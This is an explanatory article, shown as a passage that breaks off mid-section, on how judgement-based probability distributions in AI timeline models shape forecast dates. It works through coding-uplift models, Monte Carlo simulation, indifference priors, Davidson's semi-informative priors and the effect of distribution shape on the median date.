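# Judgement-based probability distributions in AI timeline models and their effect on the forecast date

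## How a timeline model turns guesses about inputs into a date

A timeline model turns assumptions about several uncertain quantities, called inputs or parameters, into a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some milestone, such as writing all of a company's software without human programmers. Typical inputs are the present ability of AI systems, the time that ability takes to double, and the level of ability the milestone requires. Where enough data exist, a modeller can estimate an input by a stated statistical procedure and obtain a fitted distribution. Often there are not enough data, because nobody has yet seen the milestone and measurements of present ability disagree. The modeller then chooses a distribution from experience, argument or intuition, and uses this judgement-based distribution in the calculation in the same way as a fitted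 one.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss other ways to forecast AI, such as expert surveys, prediction markets and scenario analysis, alongside "compute-centric" models, which project from trends in computing power and investment. They consider the whole field immature, partly because it lacks forecasts that have already come due, which are needed to check a forecaster's record. They also show how much the forecast date depends on the choice of milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

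The main argument for building a model from guesses is openness. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that its forecasters would hold views about AI dates with or without a model, and that a model lets other people see which trends and arguments produce those views. It acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are grounded in data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses".

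Two of the milestones these forecasters use concern software, since a company that automates its programming can build its next AI faster. The first is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. It comes from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. Daniel Filan describes the scenario as a story about the near future combined with numerical forecasts in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the forecasters. The group's later work uses the Automated Coder, a milestone reached when the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland considers the superhuman coder similar but somewhat more demanding.

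A forecaster also needs a way to measure how close AI is to a milestone. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a set success rate. A time horizon means little without its success rate. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model, released in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

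Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computation, a training run that uses it counts as ten times larger. Several timeline models set the effective compute that a milestone requires and then estimate when the leading company will have that much.

The model produces a distribution of dates, which forecasters usually summarise by percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving. The milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after the median, or 50th percentile. The 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a distribution for the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, assuming that development goes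 as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's had its 10th percentile in January 2027, its median in November 2027 and its 90th percentile in April 2030. The interval is lopsided, with ten months before the median and twenty-nine after it. Distributions of AI dates tend to have this shape because a future milestone could be decades away but cannot arrive before the date of the forecast.

### A model with three inputs

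The August update contains a model small enough to work through by hand. It is meant as an alternative to time horizon, because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Kokotajlo had already cut his median estimate of the required time horizon from three years to one in April 2026, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) similarly argues that time horizon may be too poorly defined to settle such questions, and that even rough estimates of a more direct measure could narrow the uncertainty.

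That measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2x means that engineers code twice as fast with AI as without it, and an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. The model assumes that AI's own contribution, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If uplift itself grew exponentially, it would have been below 1x before some point in the past, implying that all AI before then slowed programmers down. Subtracting 1 avoids this because uplift then approaches 1x, or no effect, further back in time.

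Write u for today's uplift, D for the number of months in which uplift minus 1 doubles, and A for the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Then

months until the milestone = D × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x for u, 5 months for D and 20x for A. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months at 5 months each. Counting from August 2026, uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November, 17x in April 2028 and 20x in May 2028.

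The same researchers also run a much larger version, the AI Futures Model, which drops some of the simplifications. In it, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more kinds of coding task, and effective compute grows at a rate that depends on the supply of chips, human staff and AI's help with the research. Kokotajlo's published median of November 2027 draws on this version and on other considerations, which is why it is earlier than May 2028. Both dates are now outdated. In November 2026, after METR had reported a marked acceleration at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a more demanding milestone, an AI that makes human researchers obsolete, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The August example is still useful because it shows every step from input to date.

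### From three numbers to three distributions

A forecaster who wants the date to reflect uncertainty about the inputs replaces each number with a distribution, which assigns more probability to some values than to others. The distribution for today's uplift might centre on 2x, with the probability falling towards 1x and a tail extending past 4x.

A Monte Carlo simulation then turns the uncertainty in the inputs into a range of dates. The computer draws one value at random from each of the three distributions, puts them into the formula and records the resulting date. Suppose it draws an uplift of 1.5x, a doubling time of 7 months and a threshold of 30x. Uplift minus 1 has to grow 58-fold, which takes 41 months and gives January 2030. The next draw might be 3x, 4 months and 15x, which gives July 2027. After ten thousand runs, the computer sorts the dates from earliest to latest. The thousandth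 date is the 10th percentile, the five-thousandth the median and the nine-thousandth the 90th percentile. The share of runs that give a date before 2028 is the model's probability that the milestone arrives before 2028.

The median of this list may differ from the date a forecaster gets by plugging in the medians of the three inputs. For a different small model in their November update, Lifland and colleagues got July or September 2027, depending on whether they accounted for uncertainty in the parameters.

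A Monte Carlo simulation does arithmetic with uncertain numbers, but it doesn't test whether the input distributions are right. More runs make the percentiles smoother but no more sound than the distributions the forecaster started with. The result can look more like a measurement than it is.

### Today's uplift: 2x

The best-controlled evidence on uplift comes from a trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025. Fifty-seven experienced open-source developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in an earlier trial and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. These are speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

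METR put little trust in the result. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. Kokotajlo also treats 1.04x as something like a floor.

A staff survey is at the other end. When Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that technical staff had compared their productivity with the model to their productivity without AI, and that the geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. (A geometric mean is an average suited to multipliers; answers of 2x and 8x average to 4x.) The answers varied widely and covered productivity in general, not just coding. METR (2026) noted, when it published its own survey, that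 they came from a poll of 130 people on the messaging service Slack.

There is good reason to distrust such answers. In METR's earlier trial, in early 2025, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was 3x for how much faster AI made their tasks, but questions about how much more valuable their work had become had medians between 1.4x and 2x. The answers probably differ because people use AI for tasks that it makes easy and that they would otherwise have skipped. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that informal polls at Anthropic had reached 12x by October 2026, and that METR regarded them as very weak evidence.

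Kokotajlo also draws on the opinion of a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had privately estimated the uplift for all AI research labour at 1.7x. The uplift for coding alone would presumably be higher. Greenblatt explains his reasoning publicly in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, where he estimates about 1.55x for labour as a whole and 1.75x for research engineering. He labels the guess low-confidence and low-precision. He objects to the 4x figure chiefly because "productivity uplift" has no fixed meaning. A respondent could mean that every employee works four times faster or that the company has four times as many employees, and the first would be worth far more to the company.

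One can also start from what engineers produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used that figure in a standard economic production function. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83x. After allowing for padded and barely useful code, he estimates roughly 2.5x. The estimate depends on a judgement as well as data, because Kwa chose "half their time" as roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

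Kokotajlo's 2x lies between a floor of 1.04x and a survey average of 4x. It is almost exactly their geometric mean, though he does not claim to have computed it that way. He says he integrated various sources, and another careful reader of the same sources could defend 1.6x or 2.5x.

### The doubling time: 5 months

The forecasters estimate the speed of growth from Anthropic's staff surveys alone. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, at roughly two months each. But Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, so Lifland and colleagues treated it as if it had appeared when Anthropic's long-run trend would have reached its level of ability. This correction stretches the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

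The two ends of this trend were measured differently. According to a footnote from the AI Futures Project, the 1.25x was a median among people selected from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, whereas the 4x was a geometric mean across a broader group of staff. The 1.25x figure also strongly affects the result, because the calculation uses only the part above 1x. If the heavy users' median had been 1.5x, the same seven months would contain 2.6 doublings instead of 3.6. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size and framing, and doubted that people can give calibrated answers to questions of this kind.

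Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but reply that a constant bias would not create a trend; the bias would have to grow considerably over time. That is a fair point, but it assumes that the two surveys have the same bias, which is hard to know because they used different statistics and different groups. METR's larger survey allows a comparison because the same people answered the same question about two dates. Their median answers were 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. On those figures, uplift minus 1 doubled in about seven months, although respondents gave the earlier value from memory and the question was about the value of their work.

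Kokotajlo's own median for the doubling time is 5 months. He lengthened the survey-based figure partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose "subjective sense" is that the doubling time is longer. This adjustment moves the date from November 2027 to May 2028 without any new measurement.

### The threshold: 20x

There is no direct evidence for the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, because no such system has existed. The forecasters instead started from the full AI Futures Model, in which the median uplift is 32x when the milestone arrives. They lowered this to 20x because that model leaves out the possibility of using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than humans would. They do not show why the adjusted figure should be 20x in particular.

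A commenter on the August post raised a more basic doubt, that uplift measures how much AI speeds up people's work, whereas the milestone depends on what AI can do without them. If even a small part of the work still needs a human, a company would not dismiss its programmers however much AI sped up the rest. The larger model addresses this by treating coding as tasks of varying difficulty and placing the milestone where AI alone can do all of them, but how difficulty varies across the tasks is itself an input. The authors still consider the threshold much less uncertain for uplift than for time horizon.

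A forecast date depends on the forecaster's judgement as well as the data. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland had access to the same surveys, trial and model. In August, after each had chosen parameters and adjusted the output for what the model leaves out, their medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Their 90th percentiles were even further apart, at April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070 respectively.

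## When a choice of distribution is arbitrary

The term "made up", which critics often use to dismiss inputs like Kokotajlo's, covers at least four different things, and some of them deserve much more trust than others. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight describes the classic method of forecasting as thinking hard and then making up some numbers, and asks how much the mathematics in a timeline model adds.

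Distributions fitted to data are the hardest to call arbitrary. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the doubling time of leading AI models' time horizon since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. METR found the interval by bootstrapping. It resampled its tasks and test runs with replacement, repeated the estimate on each sample and recorded how much the results varied. Anyone who runs the same procedure on the same data will get nearly the same distribution.

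Sometimes a forecaster starts from fitted trends and adjusts them by judgement. In *Timelines Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) started from three estimates of the doubling time: 7 months on METR's tasks for 2019–2025, 3.5 months on the same tasks from 2024 onward, and 2.5 months on a separate set of programming problems. They chose a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9, reasoning that the longer trends are more robust but the recent ones are faster. The median did not come from a formula, but the three estimates limit how far from it a reasonable person could go.

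Other inputs are based on stated reasons rather than a series of measurements. Lifland and Jurkovic's second model adds up the gaps, in months of progress, between success on a research benchmark and real work at an AI company. One of these gaps is specialisation, which means learning the skills specific to frontier AI development. Lifland gave it a median of 1.7 months, reasoning that adapting a model to a particular use is usually quick and that the benchmark's tasks already resemble the real work. A reader who disputes those reasons can change the number accordingly.

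The same model ends with an allowance for difficulties that nobody has thought of. Lifland put it at 5.5 months, Jurkovic at 3, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch at 14.7. Some allowance is sensible, but because the difficulties are unknown, there is little reason to prefer 5.5 months to 3 or 14.7. A choice is strictly arbitrary only when the person making it has no reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

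Many inputs are partly arbitrary, because reasons narrow the range and the forecaster must then pick a value within it. For example, none of Kokotajlo's reasons for a threshold of 20x favours it over 15x or 25x. If his other two medians are unchanged, the Automated Coder is 19 months away at 15x and 23 months away at 25x, so choosing between them moves the date by only four months. Halstead made a similar choice in the August update. To allow for AI speeding up hardware production, he limited the time from the Automated Coder to a more capable later system, giving equal probability to a cap of two years, five years or ten years, or no cap. His argument supports a cap, but it does not single out those four options or their equal weights.

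When forecasters have no good reason to choose one distribution over another, their wish for a particular date can influence the choice without their noticing. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose parameters. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

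### Judgement inside a fit

A subjective Bayesian would reject the contrast between made-up distributions and real ones, because on this view a probability is a person's degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out the standard theory, which requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability and to change in a fixed way when the person learns something. These rules do not determine which prior to start from, so two people can follow them perfectly and still disagree about the date. On this view, every prior is equally made up. Lifland and Jurkovic take a practical version of this position in a note they added in December 2025, defending their use of intuitive judgement as unavoidable.

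Fitted distributions also depend on judgement, because somebody has to choose the data, the period and the curve. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 after it added, removed and revised tasks. Even in the new set, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The choice of period matters more. METR's doubling time is 196 days if the trend begins in 2019, 131 if it begins in 2023 and 89 if it begins in 2024. At those rates, the twelve doublings needed to go from a time horizon of half an hour to one of roughly a working year would take 6.4, 4.3 or 2.9 years. The interval around the 131-day estimate, 107 to 161 days, includes neither 89 nor 196, because bootstrapping accounts for chance in the selection of tasks but keeps the starting year fixed.

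The choice of curve affects the time horizons themselves, before any trend is fitted to them. METR assumes that an AI's success rate falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, and reads the time horizon off that curve. In a March analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) tried eleven other ways of fitting the results of Claude Opus 4.6. Across the reasonable alternatives, the model's 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% time horizon by a factor of 2. The standard curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, which is better than the model really did, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on those short tasks, the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

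All this supports the subjective Bayesian's claim that judgement is everywhere, but it doesn't make every choice equally arbitrary. METR tested its curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and comparing the predictions with the omitted results. A curve with the same steepness for every AI model predicted best. Nobody can yet test an allowance for unknown difficulties this way.

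A distribution described as "fitted" may still be based on people's judgements rather than measurements. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) fits the distribution of arrival dates in its economic model to forecasts from Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, and Metaculus, a forecasting website.

### The search for a neutral prior

A modeller with no reason to prefer one distribution might use the principle of indifference, which is to give possibilities equal probability if there is no reason to think one likelier than another. *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference* (Shackel, 2007) describes the principle as supposed to suffice for assigning probabilities rationally. It works well for an ordinary die, where there is no reason to favour any of the six faces. A doubling time has no such list of possibilities, and the resulting distribution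 depends on how the modeller describes the doubling time.

Suppose a modeller knows only that a doubling time lies between 2 and 10 months. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the median is 6 months. But the modeller could just as well describe the same quantity as a rate of between 0.1 and 0.5 doublings per month. If every rate is equally likely, the median is 0.3 doublings per month, or a doubling time of 3.3 months. The chance of a doubling time under 4 months is 25% in the first case and 62.5% in the second. At the median, twelve doublings take 72 months in the first case and 40 in the second, so the forecast differs by almost three years even though the modeller has the same information in both cases.

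The two distributions differ because equal steps in time are not equal steps in rate. Doubling times from 6 to 10 months take up half of the range in months but only a sixth of the range in doublings per month. Joseph Bertrand published the best-known case of this problem in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it, and found answers of one half, one third and one quarter, depending on how the chord was picked. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) interpret this result as a proof that relabelling the possibilities can change the probabilities that the principle of indifference assigns to them.

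A further difficulty is that a flat distribution expresses a definite view rather than ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Mark Kaplan, distinguishes being indifferent between two options, which means having concluded that they are equally good, from being undecided, which means having reached no conclusion. Someone who gives equal probability to every doubling time from 2 to 10 months has likewise concluded that 9 to 10 months is exactly as likely as 2 to 3. Some philosophers therefore prefer to represent an undecided person's beliefs by a set of distributions.

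Statisticians have proposed several fixes, including Harold Jeffreys's prior, which gives the same probabilities however one expresses the quantity. It weights each value by how sharply the expected data would distinguish it from nearby values (formally, by the square root of the Fisher information). This solves the problem of months and rates, but it requires the modeller to specify how the data will be collected. For an unknown chance of success q, the prior density is proportional to 1/√(q(1 − q)) if the researcher plans to count successes in a fixed number of trials. If the researcher, with the same knowledge of q, instead plans to wait for the first success, the density is proportional to 1/(q√(1 − q)), which puts far more weight on tiny values of q.

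The maximum entropy method picks the most spread-out distribution, as measured by entropy, that is consistent with what the modeller knows, such as a range or an average. If the modeller knows only the average of a positive quantity, the method gives an exponential distribution, in which the probability falls steadily as the values rise. If the modeller knows only a range, it gives a flat distribution. But the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the scale, so the method gives back the median of 6 when applied to months and 3.3 when applied to rates.

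A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a doubling time between 2 and 4 months is as likely as one between 4 and 8. It treats doubling times and rates alike, because the reciprocal of a log-uniform variable is also log-uniform. For a range of 2 to 10 months, the median doubling time is about 4.5 months, so twelve doublings take about 54 months. But the modeller still has to choose the ends of the range, and moving the upper end from 10 months to 20 lengthens the forecast from 54 months to 76.

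The forecast from a log-uniform prior also depends on which quantity the prior is applied to. Suppose a forecaster knows only that today's coding uplift is between 1.1x and 4x. A log-uniform prior on uplift has a median of 2.1x. But the simple model uses uplift minus 1, which is between 0.1 and 3. A log-uniform prior on that quantity has a median of 0.55, which is an uplift of 1.55x. With Kokotajlo's medians for the other inputs, the Automated Coder is about 21 months away under the first prior and about 26 months away under the second. Each repair makes some choices unnecessary, but the modeller still has to justify the rest.

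### A forecast from almost no information

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to build an AI timeline from very little information. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI research, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that AGI has not arrived.

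Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed the chance of a sunrise was unknown but the same every day, and gave equal probability to every value of that chance from 0 to 1. The answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Applied to 64 years of AI research without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the sixteen years to 2036.

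The rule gives implausibly high probabilities when applied from 1956. It implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years rises to 99%. Davidson concludes that forecasters should not trust priors justified by simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy here, and should start from the record of comparable projects.

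Davidson's remedy is to replace Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability, p, that the forecaster chooses. His usual prior for q, the unknown chance that any one trial succeeds, has a density proportional to (1 − q)^(1/p − 2) and a mean of p. When p is one half, the exponent is zero, so every value of q is equally likely and the prior is Laplace's.

Now suppose that n trials fail. If the chance of success is q, a run of n failures has probability (1 − q)^n. Bayes's theorem says to multiply the prior by this, which gives a density proportional to (1 − q)^(1/p + n − 2). That is the original formula with 1/p + n in place of 1/p, so its average follows at once:

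chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures = 1 / (1/p + n)

The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is one minus the product of the chances of failure in each trial. In that product, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of at least one success is m / (1/p + n + m − 1).

Seventy years have passed since 1956. With one trial a year, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 5.6% if the first-trial probability p is 1/100, 2.6% if p is 1/300 and 0.9% if p is 1/1000. Laplace's rule, which sets p at 1/2, would give 12%.

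The formula also separates two sources of scepticism about AGI, a low initial estimate and the record of failed attempts. If p is 1/100, seventy failures reduce the chance for the coming year from 1 in 100 to 1 in 170. If p is 1/1000, they reduce it only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,070. A person who thinks AGI very unlikely must therefore have expected it to be extremely hard from the start, because decades of failure do not lower the chance enough to justify that view by themselves.

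### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson looked for p in four groups of comparable cases. He listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from the list, he put p at about 1/300. For technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020, he reasoned that a p above 1/100 would imply implausibly many breakthroughs within ten years. Counting two past developments that transformed work and society gave an upper limit of 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures had been solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. The data on conjectures were the best, but Davidson considered them the least relevant. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

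His p is thus a judgement with stated reasons, and the forecast depends heavily on it. In *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of the report, the AI research group Epoch AI considers the choice of comparable cases one of the most important parts of the framework.

The definition of a trial matters as well. A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Research effort and computation were both growing fast, so the last two definitions fit many more trials into the years before 2036. Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were:

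| What counts as a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

A start in 2000 is defensible because computers comparable in power to the brain first became affordable around then. It raises the estimate by leaving out more than four decades of failures. The effect is large only when p is high, because failures change the estimate little when p is low. With calendar years and a p of 1/1000, the estimate is 1.5% for either start.

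One could also argue for a much earlier start, since people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally, with a p of 1/300, cuts the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. But a Bronze Age year contained far less technological progress than a recent one. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the estimate rose to about 3%.

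Davidson combined the three kinds of trial by giving each an initial weight of 30%, with the remaining 10% going to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This produced his central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other choices that he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He says he set the weights by intuition, so the framework still relies on arbitrary choices, but it lets readers see and change them.

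One objection to modelling research as a series of draws with a fixed chance of success is that later work builds on earlier work. Davidson tested this with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Success is then very unlikely in the early years, but after a few decades the yearly chance is within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This agreement depends on both models having the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years and on neither assuming anything about how many steps remain. Someone who thinks that many independent steps remain could justify a much lower estimate.

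### What the prior is for

Davidson left out all evidence about what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and how much computation AGI might need. He meant the result as a starting point to combine with that evidence, and thought it would be of little use for a project whose rate of progress people can measure.

This omission has mattered more and more since 2021. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The estimate falls because his framework counts those years only as further failures and does not account for progress during them. That progress was very fast, with METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon rising from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

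The prior can still show how strong the newer evidence has to be. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI within ten years is 2.6%, or odds of about 1 to 37. To reach even odds, a forecaster must think the evidence since 1956 is about 37 times more likely if AGI is less than ten years away than if it is not. The factor is 17 for p = 1/100 and 107 for p = 1/1000.

How much the choice of p still matters depends on the size of that factor. If a forecaster puts it at 30, the three values of p give 64%, 45% and 22%, so the choice is still important. If the factor is 1,000, they give 98%, 96% and 90%. No standard procedure derives the factor from the data, so a forecaster who starts from Davidson's prior must still judge how strongly to weigh the recent evidence.

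## How the shape of each input and the links between inputs move the date

Many different distributions fit the 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months that Lifland and Jurkovic gave for the doubling time of AI's time horizon, and they lead to different forecast dates.

Lifland and Jurkovic used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the bell-shaped normal curve. Its 80% interval runs from 2.5 to 9 months, and its median is the geometric mean of those two ends, √(2.5 × 9), or 4.7 months. A uniform distribution, in which every value between two limits is equally likely, must run from 1.7 to 9.8 months to have the same 80% interval, and its median is 5.75 months.

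A simplified version of their first model converts this difference into years. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in early 2025, and ends at ten working years of 2,000 hours each, Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs. That is an 80,000-fold increase, or 16.3 doublings. If the doubling time never changes, these doublings take 6.4 years at the lognormal's median doubling time and 7.8 years at the uniform's.

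The table below adds two more distributions with the same 80% interval. In the triangular one, the probability rises linearly to a peak, set here at 4 months, then falls linearly to zero. The other is uniform over doublings per month instead of months per doubling. In all four distributions, the 16.3 doublings take 3.4 years at the 10th percentile and 12.2 years at the 90th.

| Distribution of the doubling time | Median doubling time | Years needed, 1st percentile | Years needed, median | Years needed, 99th percentile |
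|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 4.7 months | 2.0 | 6.4 | 21 |
| Triangular, peak at 4 months | 5.2 months | 1.5 | 7.1 | 15 |
| Uniform in months | 5.75 months | 2.4 | 7.8 | 13 |
| Uniform in doublings per month | 3.9 months | 3.1 | 5.3 | 17 |

The median date varies by two and a half years among distributions with the same stated interval. Even rounding changes the date. Lifland and Jurkovic describe their median as about 4.5 months, but a lognormal with their interval has a median of 4.7 months, and over 16.3 doublings the difference comes to four months.

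One reason to prefer a lognormal is that a doubling time cannot be negative, and a normal distribution with this interval would put about 1% of its probability below zero. Rook and Kerman (2015), in *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals*, also explain why lognormals are common in practice. When many independent factors multiply, the logarithm of the product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. Progress in AI plausibly depends on several factors that multiply, such as the amount of computation and the efficiency of algorithms, so a lognormal is a sensible default for a doubling time, though there are too few factors for this result to guarantee that the distribution is lognormal.

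### Tails, cut-offs and "never"

The four distributions agree at the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the choice of family matters most outside them. The lognormal gives a 3% chance that the doubling time is longer than a year, while the uniform distribution in months gives no chance of that. A forecaster who states only an 80% interval hasn't said how likely such a long doubling time is, so the probability depends on the software's default distribution.

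Sometimes the curve does not match the forecaster's view. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder must handle real projects that take a human about six months, with an 80% interval from one week to twelve years. He wrote that he would have preferred a fatter upper tail than a lognormal gives, but he kept the lognormal because he expected time horizons of several years to grow very quickly, so a longer required horizon would add little time. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the tail of one input depend on a judgement about another.

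Modellers can also truncate a distribution, which means ruling out values beyond some limit and sharing their probability among the rest. If Lifland and Jurkovic had ruled out doubling times above 12 months, the median in the stripped-down model would have come forward by less than two months, the 90th percentile by about ten months (from 12.2 years to 11.3), and the 99th by more than five years (from 21 to 15). The cut would therefore matter mainly to someone planning for the slow case.

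Reserving some probability for "never" has the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI never reaches the milestone and spreads the other 90% as before. The overall median is then the 56th percentile of the old distribution, because 50 is about 56% of 90. In the stripped-down model this moves the median from 6.4 to 6.9 years. The forecast also no longer has a finite 90th percentile, because only 90% of the probability falls on any date. With a 20% chance of "never", the median moves to 7.6 years.

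*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people attending three AI conferences in 2018. Respondents gave the number of years until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of performing various shares of paid human tasks. The researchers treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer. The researchers left those answers out of the numerical analysis because they could not fit a curve to them, so the most sceptical answers do not affect the combined forecast. Counting them as "never" would move the median for the hardest tasks to about the 55th percentile of the remaining respondents.

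### The shape behind a survey result

Survey analysts also choose a distribution family. Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, as did the analysts of a much larger series of surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Like the lognormal, the gamma is a lopsided distribution for positive quantities, but it has a thinner upper tail.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked how much this mattered in the 2023 answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three points. The mismatch was severe for some respondents. One gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. The fitting method made such errors more likely because it minimised squared differences in probability. By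 that measure, 99.98% is close to 90%, even though it leaves almost none of the respondent's 10% doubt. Adamczewski found no justification for the gamma in the earlier analyses and knew of no strong argument for any other family of distributions.

He then replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three answers, and the combined forecast hardly changed. He had developed those curves as a proprietary product, so he had no obvious motive to find that they made little difference. The method of combining respondents' answers mattered far more. Taking the median probability for each year, instead of the average, gave a more concentrated forecast, with less chance of very early or very late dates.

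This is reassuring about surveys but does not carry over to a timeline model. Most of the individual fits in the survey were acceptable, and one person's inaccurate tail has little effect on the combined result from many people. A timeline model has a single distribution for each input, often from one person, so an error in its shape is not averaged out.

### Multiplying inputs and adding them

So far only one input has been uncertain. When several inputs are uncertain, the effect of their distributions' widths on the median depends on the arithmetic the model uses to combine them.

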